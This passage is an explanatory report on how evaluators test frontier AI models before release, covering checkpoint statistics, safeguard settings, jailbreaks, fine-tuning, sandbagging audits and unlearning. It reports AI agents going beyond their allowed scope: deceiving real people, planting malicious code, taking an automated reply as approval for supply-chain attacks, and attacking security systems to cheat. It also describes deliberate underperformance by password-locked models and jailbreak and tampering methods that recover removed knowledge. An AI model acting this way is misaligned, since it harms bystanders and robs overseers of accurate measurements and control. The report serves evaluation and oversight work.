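Ten runs of each checkpoint are too few to show that the success rate doubled, as the first two rows might suggest. Fisher's exact test, a standard way to check, gives the probability that luck alone would split the nine successes at least this unevenly if both checkpoints had the same chance of success.

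There are 167,960 ways to choose which 9 of the 20 runs succeed. In 25,200 of them, exactly three of the successes belong to the first checkpoint. In 5,400 it has two, in 450 it has one, and in 10 it has none. Doubling the total, to include equally uneven splits in the other direction, gives

$$p = 2 \times \frac{25{,}200 + 5{,}400 + 450 + 10}{167{,}960} \approx 0.37$$

Two equally capable checkpoints would therefore produce a gap this large more than a third of the time. Researchers usually treat a difference as established only when this probability is below 0.05.

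The Cooling Tower results add some evidence of improvement. If the first checkpoint also had ten attempts there, the difference between zero and three successes alone gives a p-value of about 0.21. An exact test on both simulations together gives about 0.07. A real improvement is therefore plausible, but the combined result still misses the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance.

The same numbers don't show that the checkpoints were equally capable, either. A 95% confidence interval for the change on The Last Ones runs from about 12 percentage points worse to 60 points better. A developer that reports "no significant difference" between two versions after ten runs of each has learned very little. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true rise from 30% to 60%, a tester would need roughly 40 to 50 runs of each version.

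Testers can learn more from each run by counting the steps the model completed, since a run that stops at step 31 is very different from one that stops at step 5. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 2 of 10 runs, compared with 3 of 10 for the first Mythos checkpoint. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that both models averaged about 22 steps. These averages are better evidence that the models were close than the difference of one completed run.

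UK AISI later gave GPT-5.5's result as 3 of 10 without explaining the change. It may have run the test again or used a different version. The Decoder called the model "GPT-5.5-Cyber" when describing the institute's chart of the later results. A difference of one run in ten is statistically negligible, but readers cannot tell which version produced each figure.

When UK AISI tested GPT-5.5's safeguards, its red-teamers found a jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then updated the safeguards. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reported that a configuration problem prevented the institute from verifying the final version. The institute's findings therefore apply to the safeguards as they were before the update.

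### Testing a proxy model

Testers who cannot get the final model early enough can plan from the start to test a substitute. The AI Security Institute has considered doing most of its testing on proxy models, which are available earlier and "sufficiently similar" to the release version. It described three open scientific questions: how to structure such tests, how to validate the results, and how to define similarity precisely.

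Under one possible definition, a proxy is similar to the released model if it has the same base model and most of the same post-training. The near-final checkpoint of o1 would easily meet this definition, yet it differed from the release in how well it followed instructions, which affected its cyber score. The last part of post-training can matter more than its length suggests.

Testers could instead call two versions similar if they score about equally well on a common set of tests. But versions that match on short questions may still differ on long agent tasks. Testers also need the release version to make the comparison, so they cannot know in advance whether the results of their weeks of work on the proxy will apply to it.

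A more useful approach is to define similarity relative to the decision at stake. Suppose the testers have fixed a score $T$ that would indicate that a model has reached a capability threshold. The proxy scores $s$, and $g$ is the largest gain they think plausible before release. A below-threshold result carries over to the release version if

$$s + g < T$$

For example, if the proxy solves 25% of the tasks and the threshold is 50%, a plausible gain of 15 points would leave the release version safely below the threshold, at 40%. A gain of 30 points, the rise observed between the two Mythos checkpoints, would put it above the threshold, at 55%. So a fairly crude proxy is good enough for a model far below the threshold, but even a near-final checkpoint may not be good enough for a model close to it.

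Estimating $g$ is the hard part, because testers would need many past cases in which someone ran the same tests on a checkpoint and on the release version that followed, and few such pairs are public. Even an estimate based on a good record might not apply to the next model if the developer changes its training methods. Testers should also allow for error in $s$, especially if the proxy had trouble with its tools.

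If a proxy for the release version can carry out an attack, a developer should assume that the release version can too unless later tests show otherwise. But the two versions' safeguards may differ, because the developer may have fixed weaknesses or introduced new ones in the meantime. A proxy is therefore more useful for finding out what a model can do than for judging the release version's safeguards.

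### Linking the tested version to the released one

Whether testers used a proxy or a near-final checkpoint, someone has to show how the version they tested relates to the released version. There are four main ways to do this, and they establish different things.

The most direct option is a short repeat test at release. A single 20-hour pass through the 30 agent tasks in the earlier example could fit into the last days before a launch. It would reveal a large change in the abilities those tasks cover, but would miss changes in any others. With only 30 runs, the margin of error can be as much as 18 percentage points in either direction, so a moderate improvement could also go unnoticed.

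Testers can make a repeat test more sensitive by choosing tasks that the checkpoint narrowly failed, or failed because of badly formatted commands, since late post-training is most likely to turn these failures into successes. These tasks will not give a fair estimate of the overall success rate, but if the release version solves several that the checkpoint never solved, the testers have reason to ask for more time.

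A developer can also provide an attestation, a formal statement of a fact that the testers cannot check directly. A useful one would name both versions and list every change between them, including any further training, new system prompts, added tools and compression. OpenAI's addition to the o1 system card was an informal example. It listed the checkpoint used for each set of tests, which readers could not have worked out themselves.

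An attestation is only as reliable as the developer's honesty and internal records. It also tends to mix facts, such as whether the base model stayed the same, with partly subjective judgments, such as whether the changes were "incremental", and the developer has an interest in how those judgments come out. Testers can reduce this problem by asking for the list of changes and deciding for themselves which matter. If they receive the list before the release, they can still choose what to retest.

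A cryptographic fingerprint, or hash, allows a much stricter check. It is a short string of characters computed from the file that holds the model's weights. If even one weight changes, the string will almost certainly change too, and if the hashing method is sound, nobody can feasibly construct a different file with the same string. The developer can give testers the fingerprint without revealing the weights. If the fingerprint at release matches the one from the test, the weights are the same.

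The fingerprints will often not match, because developers keep training until late in the process. Testers can't tell from a mismatch whether the change was trivial or dramatic, and compression alone is enough to cause one. A match covers the system prompt, tools and classifiers only if the developer fingerprints those as well. Since the model runs on the developer's servers, testers also need some assurance that the fingerprinted file is the one answering customers' requests. An inspector or specialised hardware could provide it, but either would require more cooperation than access to the model's outputs.

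The remaining option needs little help from the developer. Once the model is public, testers can send the same prompts to the released version and the checkpoint and compare the outputs statistically. They need many samples from each version, because models choose their words partly at random and can answer the same question differently. A difference between the versions will show up across those samples in how often each answer appears.

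This comparison can detect an undisclosed change, but it is a poor way to tell whether the change matters. A new system prompt can change the style of every answer without affecting the model's ability to write an exploit. A dangerous difference might appear only on prompts that the testers didn't try or that the public version refuses to answer. A developer that recognised the testers' accounts could serve them a different model, so the testers should use ordinary customer accounts for at least part of the comparison. They also need the old checkpoint to stay available after the launch, and should get the developer to agree to this before testing starts.

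The comparison also comes too late to affect the release decision, although it can still show whether a developer's attestation was accurate. Before release, the most practical approach is probably to get a list of changes from the developer and then run a repeat test aimed at those changes. A fingerprint is worth adding when the developer says nothing has changed, because it can confirm or refute that claim.

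Any such link applies only to the version on sale at the time. On 17 December 2024, twelve days after releasing o1, OpenAI launched an improved version and stated that the system card did not cover it. The AI Security Institute has suggested testing again after significant changes to a released system, such as new tools, longer context windows (the amount of text a model can take in at once) or further training for a particular field. To do that, testers need the developer to tell them about such changes.

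## Choosing whether safeguards are on or off

The testers and the developer have to agree on which safeguards will be running, as well as which version of the model will be tested. To find out what the model can do, testers need a version that does not refuse requests, with nothing screening its output. They need the complete system that customers will use if they are testing whether the safeguards are good enough. Both questions usually matter under safety frameworks, because capability thresholds concern the model's abilities and the decision to release a model above a threshold depends on its safeguards.

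A model can reach OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, for example, by planning and carrying out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal. The definition doesn't mention safeguards, so testing with the safeguards off is the right way to decide whether a model has reached the threshold. That test can't show whether OpenAI protected the model well enough to release it.

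### Four set-ups

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), which describes how the company prepared GPT-6 Astra for release, lists several layers of safeguards: trained refusals, classifiers, and later detection and disruption of misuse. Trained refusals are part of the model's weights, so testers who want to remove them need a different version of the model, usually a helpful-only one that the developer trained to follow instructions but not to refuse harmful requests. Classifiers are separate from the model, so the developer can switch them off without changing the model's abilities.

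Each of these two layers can be on or off, which gives four set-ups. In the table, a high score means that the testers often got the model to complete a dangerous task.

| | Classifiers off | Classifiers on |
|---|---|---|
| **Trained refusals off** | High: the model has the ability. Low: it may lack the ability, or the testers may not have brought it out. | High: the classifiers miss many dangerous requests. Low: the classifiers work, or the model lacks the ability. |
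| **Trained refusals on** | High: the model has the ability and its refusals often fail. Low: the model refuses, or it lacks the ability. | High: both layers often fail. Low: the safeguards held against these attempts, or the model lacks the ability. |

Testers can rule out the safeguards as the cause of a low score only in the top-left set-up. In the other three, they need to compare the score with the top-left result before they can attribute a low score to the safeguards.

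Suppose a model completes 60 of 100 dangerous tasks with its refusals and classifiers both off, 25 with only the refusals on, 10 with only the classifiers on, and 4 with both on. The 60 is the best evidence of what the model can do, and the 4 is the best evidence of what gets past the safeguards. Someone who saw only the 4 could not tell this model from a much weaker one with no safeguards.

Testers also can't work out the combined result by testing each layer separately. If the two layers failed independently, about 60 × 25/60 × 10/60 ≈ 4 tasks would get through both. But a request disguised well enough to get past one layer may also get past the other, so as many as 10 tasks could get through both.

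Many published safety figures come from the bottom-left set-up. OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an older model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains that the company runs its jailbreak tests without the safeguards it uses in production, so they measure only one layer of protection. Without the other layers, a 91.5% refusal rate would be poor protection, because attackers can try again. If each attempt had an 8.5% chance of success and the attempts were independent, an attacker who made ten would succeed at least once about 59% of the time. Real attempts are not independent, so this calculation is only an illustration.

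The bottom-right set-up is the closest to what customers use, but it may still leave out monitoring and account bans. Testers may also have more than one deployed system to test. OpenAI gives some users wider access for defensive security work through its Daybreak Blue programme, and its published benchmark results for Astra's hacking ability came from that configuration rather than the default one. Testers who check safeguards only on the default product will learn little about what someone with Daybreak Blue access could do.

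NIST has said that CAISI often receives models with reduced or removed safeguards. "Safeguards reduced" is too vague a description of a test, because a model without classifiers may still refuse requests, and a reader needs to know which layers of safeguards were off.

### Mistaking refusals for inability

An automated test usually marks each answer as right or wrong and counts a refusal as wrong. If a model refuses 30 of 100 questions about dangerous biology and answers 50 of the other 70 correctly, its score is 50%. Leaving out the refused questions raises the score to 71%. Neither figure measures the model's ability, because the refused questions are probably the most dangerous ones, which may be harder or easier than the rest.

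Testers can find outright refusals by searching the model's answers. But a model may instead give a vague answer or omit a crucial step, which looks the same as being unable to answer. Charnock and colleagues note that access to a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering, can help testers distinguish refusals from real limits in ability. A more direct method is to give a helpful-only model the questions that were refused or answered vaguely.

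If refusals lower a model's test score, the developer might wrongly conclude that the model falls below the threshold for stronger safeguards, even though a jailbreak could remove the safeguard that caused the refusals.

The testers' accounts can also affect the number of refusals. OpenAI has trained Astra to refuse a wider range of cyber requests from accounts the company considers higher risk. A tester who spends a week asking for exploits may well end up in that group, and would then see more refusals than an ordinary customer. Testers should ask the developer how its systems classify their accounts.

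### Whether a helpful-only model has the same abilities

A helpful-only model is a substitute for the release version, so it raises the same problem as any other proxy. How its abilities compare with those of the release version depends partly on how the developer made it.

To make a version with safeguards off, the developer can copy the model before refusal training and finish the copy separately. If the copy gets less of the later training, it may be worse at using tools or at long tasks. The developer can instead train the finished model to comply, but this could damage some of its other skills, or add dangerous knowledge if the training examples contain any. Refusal training may also change abilities, for instance if the release version has learned to give vague answers about a whole subject.

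The institutes and the developers seem to have published little on how large these effects are. Testers can estimate them for a particular model by giving both versions harmless tasks that need skills similar to those the dangerous tasks need, such as ordinary programming or planning a routine laboratory procedure. Neither version is likely to refuse these tasks, so a difference in their scores probably reflects a difference in ability. If the release version solves 70% of the harmless tasks and the helpful-only version solves 60%, the helpful-only version's score on the dangerous tasks is probably too low as well.

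Equal scores are reassuring but not conclusive, because the training may have affected only the dangerous subject. Testers can therefore also try to get past the release version's refusals with a jailbreak or by fine-tuning the model. If the jailbroken release version solves a dangerous task that the helpful-only version failed, testers should count that task as one the model can do.

None of this arises when the developer only switches off classifiers, because the underlying model is unchanged. The model's trained refusals may still lower its score.

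### The cyber runs of July 2026

In the July 2026 runs, agents tried to deceive real people and plant malicious code. The cyber classifiers were off and the agents had internet access. UK AISI's *Incident Report* says that both choices had been common practice, and that internet access let the agents download tools and work in conditions closer to a capable human attacker's.

The institute was using seven models to compare a new simulated network with an existing one. The 19 unsanctioned actions came from 10 of the 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them in 9 of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other 2 in 1 of its 35 runs.

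These figures work out to rates of 21% and 3%, but the runs were not independent. One agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, with instructions for reusing its accounts and files. Later agents found and used them, so the 21% may overstate how often an agent would start such behaviour on its own.

The classifiers were only one of several unusual conditions. In some runs, a mistake in the task prompt made the challenge appear to the agent impossible to solve within the intended scope. Nobody had told the agents to avoid social engineering or limit their internet use, although OpenAI notes that the prompt identified the networks they could attack and named several systems that were off limits. UK AISI found that the prompt error did not fully explain the misbehaviour, because some agents misbehaved even when they had the instructions needed to solve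 the task as intended. To learn how much each condition contributed, the institute would need further runs that changed one condition at a time.

UK AISI wrote that the behaviour was "possible, sustained, and new", but that it could not yet say how likely the behaviour was in other contexts. It tested the models in configurations that were not commercially available. The runs therefore can't show whether the classifiers would have stopped the agents, and they are not evidence that either developer released a model with inadequate safeguards. They are more relevant to places where people use models without classifiers, which may include the developers' own research teams.

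### GPT-6 Astra with its classifiers off

UK AISI then looked for similar behaviour in GPT-6 Astra before its release, this time entirely in simulation. It reported on its blog that unsanctioned supply-chain attacks, which reach victims through software they depend on, were more frequent than with earlier OpenAI models.

Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed a supply chain attack in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%, and GPT-5.5 in none. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* gives the same figures but adds that GPT-5.5 had a smaller set of tests, so its zero is weaker evidence of good behaviour.

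Help Net Security reported that the cyber classifiers were off, while Eastern Eye wrote that OpenAI's standard safeguards were not used, which could mean that Astra had no trained refusals either. Help Net Security's description is more likely to be right because it names the component that was off. If Astra was the ordinary model without its classifiers, the result shows that its training did not reliably prevent the attacks. The result shows much less about the version customers use if Astra was a helpful-only model, meaning one without trained refusals.

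Astra often asked for permission before it attacked. It received an automated reply to use its best judgement, which it sometimes treated as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. After UK AISI rewrote the instructions to specify that only the listed local systems were in scope, Astra still occasionally completed an attack. These attacks are stronger evidence of misbehaviour than those in the original runs, because Astra was less likely to have misunderstood its limits. But UK AISI named simulation awareness as the main limitation, meaning that Astra may have acted differently because it noticed signs that the environment was not real.

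OpenAI's own tests gave the opposite ranking. The company gave models very hard hacking tasks in an environment where they could cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. OpenAI also ran these tests without its cyber safeguards, so the safeguard setting probably doesn't explain the disagreement. More likely, the two tests offered different temptations. OpenAI had based its test on its agents' attack on Hugging Face in July. It later added a caution to the system card that seeing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable across settings.

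Neither test measured what customers could get Astra to do. UK AISI noted that OpenAI's standard safeguards are meant to block the behaviour it saw, but testing whether they do would require repeating the simulation with the safeguards on.

### Reading an unprotected result as a risk to users

Reports on Zero Energy, UK AISI's hardest simulated company network, show how easily readers can lose track of whether safeguards were on or off. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, reported that GPT-6.2 Astra solved the simulation in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it finished. He quoted the institute's warning that real attackers would still face safeguards and monitoring, but added that these might not meaningfully stop an attack. He may be right, but the test was run with safeguards off, so it can't support that claim.

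OpenAI says the public version of GPT-6.2 Astra has stricter limits than the one UK AISI tested, and that its cybersecurity functions require separate verification. OpenAI's statement appears in UNIAN's *GPT-6.2 Astra від OpenAI розв'язала найскладнішу кіберзадачу за п'ять годин і $50*, a Ukrainian summary of a report in The Guardian. The statement does not show that these safeguards work.

Other conditions of the test limit what it shows about real companies. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that a mistake in the network's configuration let the models reach protected internal services directly. UK AISI had also turned off a Windows security feature that did not work well in the simulation. In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre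 cautioned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation.

The result is still useful evidence even though the safeguards were off. The models received a goal but no plan for reaching it, so the test measured something close to the ability that OpenAI's Critical threshold describes. It therefore gives some independent support to OpenAI's decision to place GPT-6 Astra above that threshold. It also indicates how much harm the safeguards have to prevent.

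### Testing the whole system

A safeguard test should run on the product that customers will use, because some faults appear only when the parts work together. When UK AISI and OpenAI worked together on ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 in 2025, they tested both single components and the complete product. UK AISI would attack a prototype, OpenAI would strengthen it, and UK AISI would attack it again. The two teams met about once a week from May until GPT-5 came out in August.

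The work produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. OpenAI responded to some by changing the product and to others by correcting its policy enforcement or training its classifiers further. Tests of the complete product found configuration faults that let harmful content in or out without triggering moderation. A test of the classifier alone would miss these faults, because a classifier can correctly judge everything it receives even when the product doesn't send it everything.

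The testers had an easier job than a criminal would, because they had inside information and faced no account bans. But the system still recorded when they set off its alarms. Near the end of the work, developing a universal jailbreak, meaning one that works on many different harmful requests, took sophisticated techniques and triggered many alarms. OpenAI reports that UK AISI thought monitoring would probably catch someone doing this and eventually lead to a ban.

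Recording the alarms is a good way to learn about a layer that is switched off, but it doesn't replace testing that layer. The conclusion depends on OpenAI acting on the alarms quickly and on attackers being unable to avoid a ban by spreading their attempts over many accounts. Testers could check both by spending the last days of the window with bans switched on and only an ordinary customer's access.

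CAISI also needed to test the complete product for its attack on ChatGPT Agent, because the attack worked only by combining weaknesses in different parts of the system. UK AISI has a similar voluntary collaboration with Anthropic, which it described alongside the OpenAI work in September 2025.

Testers have so far found some way past every system's safeguards, so it is more useful to measure how much effort that took. According to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, published in December 2025, the time UK AISI's staff needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, roughly a 40-fold increase. In February 2026 the institute announced an automated technique for generating such jailbreaks against the best-defended systems, and this may have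 reduced the effort again.

Most frameworks require "adequate" or "sufficient" safeguards, but safeguards that take experts several hours to bypass could be enough for one risk and far too weak for another. The tester and the developer should therefore agree before testing on how much resistance counts as adequate.

### Checking that a repair worked

Developers usually change their safeguards after a successful attack, so the testers' findings no longer describe the current system. This happened with GPT-5.5. A universal jailbreak led the developer to repair the safeguards, but UK AISI could not verify the repaired version because of a configuration problem. Digital Watch reported that the jailbreak had also worked in longer tasks where the model acted as an agent.

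UK AISI's blog listed no follow-up on those safeguards up to 26 October 2026, though the institute may have checked them later without publishing the result. Public evidence from outside OpenAI therefore does not establish whether the repaired safeguards work. Anyone judging whether OpenAI kept to its framework has to rely on the company's own assessment that the final safeguards were sufficient. That assessment may be correct, but the government test does not support it.

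A proper check of a repair has several steps.

1. The testers confirm that they have the final configuration, ideally by using an ordinary customer account.
2. They repeat the original attack on all the requests it worked on, several times each.
3. They try variations of the attack, since the developer may have blocked only its exact form.
4. They search for a new attack, spending at least as long as they needed to find the first one.

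The second step is a regression test, which shows only that an old attack no longer works. OpenAI says it ran such tests on Astra, along with new rounds of automated attacks. Outside testers can do both if the repair arrives early enough. If they needed ten hours to find the first jailbreak and receive the repaired system two hours before the window closes, they can repeat the old attack but learn very little about new ones. Testers should therefore set a date after which the developer will not change the safeguards, and keep the last few days of the window for checking them.

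Even then, the result can soon go out of date, because a developer can adjust a classifier at any time after release. Testers who can't count on being told about such changes can periodically repeat a small part of the test on the public product.

### Reporting results with and without safeguards

Ideally, a tester would report two results for each dangerous ability, one with the safeguards off and one with the full system. The difference between them shows how much the safeguards reduce the danger. Suppose two models each complete 4 of 100 dangerous tasks as deployed, but with safeguards off, one completes 60 and the other 5. A new jailbreak or a theft of the weights would make the first model far more dangerous and the second only slightly more so, a difference that testing only the deployed systems would not reveal.

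The two results also help to show which promise a developer may have broken. If the model scores above the threshold without safeguards but the developer declared it below, the developer's determination was wrong. If the developer declared it above the threshold and released it with safeguards that fail easily, the determination was right but the safeguards were inadequate. A single score from the deployed system can't distinguish these cases. The 2024 test of o1 couldn't either, because the testers' version lacked some of the planned mitigations.

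Publishing both results carries two risks. A high score without safeguards makes a striking headline, as Zero Energy did, and a detailed account of which layer failed could help an attacker. Testers can reduce the second risk by giving the developer the details and publishing only the scores, the settings and the effort involved.

### The risks of sharing an unprotected model

Testing without safeguards requires giving evaluators a model that will help with attacks. The model could leak, and Charnock and colleagues point out that a malicious evaluator could use a helpful-only model to carry out a cyberattack. Another danger is that agents may target real people even when the testers have no harmful intent, as happened in the July runs.

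These risks are a reason to limit how testers use the model. Besides keeping the model on its own servers, the developer can record what testers do and give each of them only the access they need for their work. For example, a team testing cyber abilities may need the cyber classifiers off, but it does not need a model that also answers questions about pathogens.

Testers also have to secure their own systems. After the July incident, UK AISI began adding finer network controls to its simulated networks, along with monitoring that can flag or block an agent's actions in real time. Staff now also have to justify internet access, which used to be the default. UK AISI ran the Zero Energy tests without internet access, which made them safer but may have lowered the scores, because the models couldn't download tools that a real attacker could use.

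If a developer still refuses to share an unprotected model, its own staff could run the tests while the institute's staff watch and choose the tasks. Fewer people would then have access to the model, but the testers couldn't experiment freely, and they would have to trust that the developer's staff tried hard to get a high score. The testers could instead use the protected model and try to break its safeguards. This takes days they could have spent measuring the model's abilities, and if they can't break the safeguards, they won't know whether the model could have done the task.

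## Deciding whether prompting is enough or deeper access is needed

Even with its safeguards switched off, a model may fail a dangerous task because the testers never found the right prompt, because it has learned to hide the ability, or because it can't do the task. Testers who see only the model's answers often can't tell which reason applies. Deeper access helps them find out, but also exposes more of what the developer wants to protect.

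### Six steps of access

| What testers get | What they can measure | What they might otherwise miss |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs | How often the model succeeds with the prompts and tools they try | Any dangerous ability, if they have no access before release |
| Reasoning traces | Why a particular attempt failed | An ability behind a refusal, a broken tool or a decision to do badly |
| Token probabilities | How close the model came to giving the right answer | An ability that shows up only once in many attempts |
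| Fine-tuning | How much the score rises after training on correct examples | An ability that none of their prompts brought out |
| Activations and gradients | What happens inside the model as it answers | Concealment that leaves no sign in the outputs |
| Weights | All of the above, with the testers' own tools | An ability that the developer's interface kept out of reach |

Charnock and colleagues class access to outputs and reasoning traces as black-box. Grey-box access adds token probabilities, fine-tuning on the testers' own data, and a limited view of the activations, which are the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. White-box access covers all the activations and the gradients, which show how a small change to each weight or input would alter the result. Testers can have white-box access without receiving a copy of the weights, because the developer can compute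 the activations and gradients on its own servers.

### What prompting can and cannot show

Testers usually report the best result they got from the prompts they tried. If $P$ is the set of prompts they tried and $s(p)$ is the model's success rate with prompt $p$, then

$$\max_{p \in P} s(p) \le \max_{\text{all } p} s(p)$$

A high score on the left shows that the model has the ability, but a low score may only mean that $P$ left out the prompt that works. Trying more prompts helps, but nobody can try them all. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, note that there are vastly more possible prompts of 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) than particles in the known universe.

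Prompting is even less reliable if the model is sandbagging. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), Taylor, Black and colleagues, most of them at UK AISI, set up a contest to see whether testers could catch a sandbagging model. A red team of three or four people prepared five models, and a blue team of about the same size had to work out which were sandbagging.

The red team used password-locking, which means training a model to do badly unless a particular signal appears in its input. The red team can then use the signal to prove that the model still has the ability. One sandbagging model, Cedar, imitated a much smaller model on almost every kind of task. The other, Oak, underperformed only on hacking challenges where the list of available tools had the usual four-space indentation, and performed normally when the indentation was two spaces.

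The other three models were not sandbagging. The red team had given two of them odd habits to attract suspicion, such as overusing double negatives. The third, Yew, was a small model padded with extra layers that did nothing, so that it looked larger.

In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours, or one working week for a team of four. It relied mainly on reading transcripts and trying different prompts, and it judged only one of the five models correctly. It suspected all three ordinary models and wrote that it was "confident that the only model that should be deployed is Cedar".

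The prompts had misled the blue team. They tried worked examples and sixteen other system prompts, including some, such as Bible verses, that should not have helped an ordinary model at all. They expected a sandbagging model to improve more than an ordinary one. But Cedar improved less than Yew, and the ordinary models each responded to different prompts, so the team had no reliable baseline.

### What reasoning and probabilities add

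Reading a model's reasoning is the easiest next step. It can show that an agent found the right method but lost its work to a software fault, or that the model considered doing badly on purpose. This only works if the reason for the failure appears in the text. The red team had trained Cedar directly to underperform, so it never had to reason about doing so. In one test, it counted eight musical instruments in a list of eleven, which looked like an ordinary mistake for a small model.

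Transcripts can also raise false suspicions about an ordinary model. The blue team used AI agents to help read the transcripts. One agent suggested that an ordinary model, which had scored 49.9% on a science test, might have aimed for almost exactly 50% to seem neither weak nor strong.

Token probabilities help when a model can do something but rarely does. Suppose it gives the correct answer to a dangerous question 2% of the time. The chance of seeing that answer at least once in 20 attempts is

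$$1 - (1 - 0.02)^{20} \approx 0.33$$

so two times out of three, the testers would see only failures. They would need 149 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing one success. If the answer is short and they know what it is, they can instead read off the probability that the model would have given it. Even a 2% success rate matters, since attackers can keep trying.

This probably would not have exposed Cedar, because the red team had trained it to match the smaller model's full set of probabilities as well as its word choices.

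### Fine-tuning on correct examples

Fine-tuning a model on a few examples helps testers tell whether it lacks an ability or whether prompting failed to bring it out, because a few examples are usually too little to teach a subject. Suppose a model answers 30% of 200 chemistry questions correctly, then scores 65% on the other 199 after testers train it on a worked answer to one of them. That example can't have contained the answers to the roughly 70 additional questions the model now gets right, so the model must have had most of that knowledge already.

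The testers still wouldn't know whether the model had been hiding its knowledge or had misunderstood what they wanted. The difference matters if they are investigating the model's honesty, but much less if they are checking a capability threshold, because the model has the ability in both cases.

If the score stays at 30%, the model is more likely to lack the ability, though the testers may have trained it badly or chosen an unhelpful example.

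The blue team tried this in the second phase of the contest, with 80 more person-hours. For each test, they trained a model on a single correct transcript from a stronger model. Cedar's scores rose sharply across the tests, and the blue team confidently identified it as sandbagging. The table shows how likely they thought each model was to be sandbagging.

| Model | Sandbagging? | After phase one | After phase two |
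|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Yes, on most tasks | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Yes, on hacking tasks only | 93% | 49% |
| Maple | No | 91% | 49% |
| Baobab | No | 92% | 92% |
| Yew | No | 95% | 95% |

The testers had now judged two models correctly. They misjudged Oak because they ran out of time to set up training on tasks that involve tools, so they never trained it on the hacking challenges. Taylor and colleagues later found that training Oak on one correct example would have raised its score on those challenges by 35 percentage points.

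The choice of training examples mattered a great deal. Training on one kind of task and testing on another worked on Cedar but would not have caught a model that, like Oak, sandbags selectively. Training the models not to refuse had no effect on either. Testers therefore need correct examples for each kind of test before they rely on a low score from it.

Password-locked models may be easier to unlock than a model that has learned on its own to hide an ability. The contest also had only one blue team, and its tests had clear right answers. The contest is good evidence that a week of prompting can miss sandbagging, but it can't show how often real models sandbag or how reliably fine-tuning would stop them. Earlier studies had also used password-locked models, including *The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter and colleagues, 2025), which compared ways of bringing out hidden abilities.

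### Recovering knowledge that a developer tried to remove

Some developers try to make a model safer by unlearning, which is further training meant to remove dangerous knowledge. Che and colleagues tested whether the knowledge was gone. They used eight unlearning methods on Llama 3, an open-weight model from Meta, and saved several checkpoints for each, giving 65 models. They tried to recover the knowledge with five attacks that changed only the input and six that tampered with the model's weights or activations.

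The table gives the percentage of correct answers on a multiple-choice test of biology knowledge that could help someone make a weapon. Guessing would score about 25%.

| Model | No attack | Best input attack | Best tampering attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Llama 3 | 70% | 75% | 71% |
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| Erasure of language memory | 24% | 38% | 71% |
| Random misdirection | 26% | 34% | 57% |
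| Tamper attack resistance | 28% | 29% | 36% |

The second model scored nearly as well as the original after tampering, but a tester limited to prompts would probably conclude that it knew almost nothing about the subject. The input attacks were not weak, since two of the five used gradients to search for effective text, which a tester with only black-box access could not have done. The method in the last row resisted tampering better but left the model barely able to write fluently.

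Fine-tuning was the most effective kind of tampering. It took at most 16 training steps and 128 examples. A single step raised the score by more than 25 points for six of the eight methods. The better of two kinds of fine-tuning matched or beat the best input attack on 64 of the 65 models.

UK AISI staff then tried the institute's private input attacks, which the rest of the team had not seen. Fine-tuning recovered at least as much as these attacks on 60 of the 65 models. The attacks recovered more on the other five, so even a fine-tuned score is not an upper limit. All 65 models came from one small base model, so the results may not hold for much larger ones.

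### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Fine-tuning is most clearly necessary when a developer plans to publish a model's weights, because anyone can then retrain it. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI staff tried to make gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models, as dangerous as they could before its release in August 2025.

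The researchers used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. For biology, they gave the model web browsing and trained it on tasks related to creating a threat. For cybersecurity, they trained it to solve hacking challenges in a coding environment. The retrained models still did worse than o3, an OpenAI model that the company had placed below its "High" threshold in both fields.

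OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the work and concluded that the larger model had not reached High capability even after this training.

This supports a below-threshold determination much better than a low score from prompting does, because few attackers could have trained the model as well as OpenAI's own staff. But the comparison with o3 only helps if OpenAI was right to place o3 below the threshold, which an outside tester would have to check separately.

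### What fine-tuning can distort

Fine-tuning meant to reveal a model's ability can instead teach the model that ability. One test in the sandbagging contest was noughts and crosses against an opponent that always played the same way. After training on a single winning game, most models won nearly every time, since they only had to repeat the moves from that game.

Oak is a less obvious case because training raised its hacking score by 35 points, while the password raised it by only 13. If the password unlocked all of Oak's hidden ability, about 22 points of the gain came from the training itself. A tester who treated the whole gain as hidden ability would have overestimated the sandbagging almost threefold.

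Ordinary models can improve too. One example raised Baobab's score on a hard science test by 10 points, and the blue team's small comparison model gained 10 points on a set of reasoning tasks. Both models may just have learned how to lay out an answer.

How testers choose the final result can add to the problem. The blue team trained each model repeatedly on its one example and kept the version with the largest gain on the test. Some of the variation between versions is luck, so this tends to overstate the improvement unless the testers score the chosen version on separate questions.

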